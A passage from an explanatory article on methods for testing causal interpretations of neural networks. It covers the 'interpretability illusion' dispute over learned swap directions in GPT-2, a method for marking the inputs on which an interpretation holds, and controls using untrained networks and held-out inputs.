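| The same direction without the part later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

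The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the team removed a part of it that should have been irrelevant, as one would expect if the swap had activated a pathway the network does not normally use. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and the team accepts it as genuine.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, states naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, and a good direction may include some of that variation. They apply the removal test to h₃, the genuine route in the small example. The part of h₃ that the output weights read is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the right answer.

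This figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its shorter length. If we rescale it to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' definition of a swap, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction v then also gives 5, so the test can't separate the two directions either way. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of v and h₃. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

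The two teams also disagree about whether there was anything to explain in the MLP. Wu and colleagues consider the search a failure because only 4% of answers changed, while GPT-2 solves over 90% of these problems. They add that a large reduction in log-odds can be trivial, for example when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That example does not fit this case well, because GPT-2 started with average odds of about 33 to 1. A 47% cut in log-odds lowers those odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a real effect even though the answer stays the same.

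Their criticism of another experiment by Makelov's team is stronger. The team learned directions for swapping facts, such as the location of a landmark, and trained each one on a single pair of facts. A direction trained that way only has to produce one known answer, so its success is weak evidence of how the model stores facts.

In practice, the two teams nearly agree on where in the network to search. When Wu's team repeated the search in GPT-2, the direction in the residual stream changed the answer as predicted about 70% of the time, while the direction in the MLP did so only 4% of the time.

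### Marking the inputs on which an interpretation holds

An accuracy of 70% could mean that an interpretation is slightly wrong everywhere, or right for most inputs and wrong for the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* proposes a way to distinguish these cases. The researchers keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, and link two inputs if swapping in both directions gives the outputs the algorithm predicts. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to these groups.

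The researchers tried this on a version of GPT-2 Small trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C". A direction at layer 7 seemed to hold the final answer, with 78% accuracy. The inputs split into those where "A and B" was true and those where it was false. When "A and B" is false, the answer is C, so the direction probably held C and not the full answer. The researchers repeated the procedure and recovered "A and B" as a separate variable, and then A. This also indicated that the model does not use the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)".

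In another test, Gemma 2 2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right statement by its position. Only 24% of pairs were linked, but the hypothesis held well for the first three statements and the last one. Among inputs selected by a classifier based on sparse-autoencoder features, 98% of swaps succeeded. A claim limited to those four positions is more useful than an average over all ten.

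A group of inputs can also have a high success rate for a trivial reason. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers tested a part of the state that was supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. Swaps had a success rate of only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a swap with no effect would also count as a success. The researchers conclude that this part of the state does not represent language in general. Anyone who reports such groups should therefore say how many inputs they cover and how often the algorithm predicts a change within them.

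### Controls that separate discovery from construction

The most direct control is to repeat the whole search on an untrained copy of the network, with the same kind of map and the same number of examples. If the copy scores as well, the trained network's score is not evidence that training produced the algorithm. A copy from just before the model learned the task is a stricter comparison, because its states already reflect much about language. The eight-layer maps failed both controls in the name task.

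Testing a map on new inputs helps if they exclude what the map could have memorised. In that experiment, no test sentence had appeared in the maps' training, but the names had. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained model, so the earlier perfect scores on its random weights had apparently depended on memorised names. On the trained model, reversible maps still matched perfectly and linear maps did fairly well.

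However, testing a map on new inputs isn't enough to show which algorithm a network uses. The reversible maps that matched both versions of "(A and B) or (B and C)" did so even on inputs that weren't used to train them. To tell the algorithms apart, researchers needed a simpler map and a rival algorithm for comparison. Researchers can therefore report accuracy for a range of maps, from single neurons to non-linear networks, and include at least one rival algorithm that gives the same answers on ordinary inputs.

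To decide how powerful a map to trust, analysts could test maps on networks trained to use a known algorithm. They could find the most powerful kind of map that still doesn't make a wrong algorithm appear to fit those networks, and then use it on the network they want to explain. This assumes that the network encodes its variables in a similar way to the test networks, which nobody has established for large language models.
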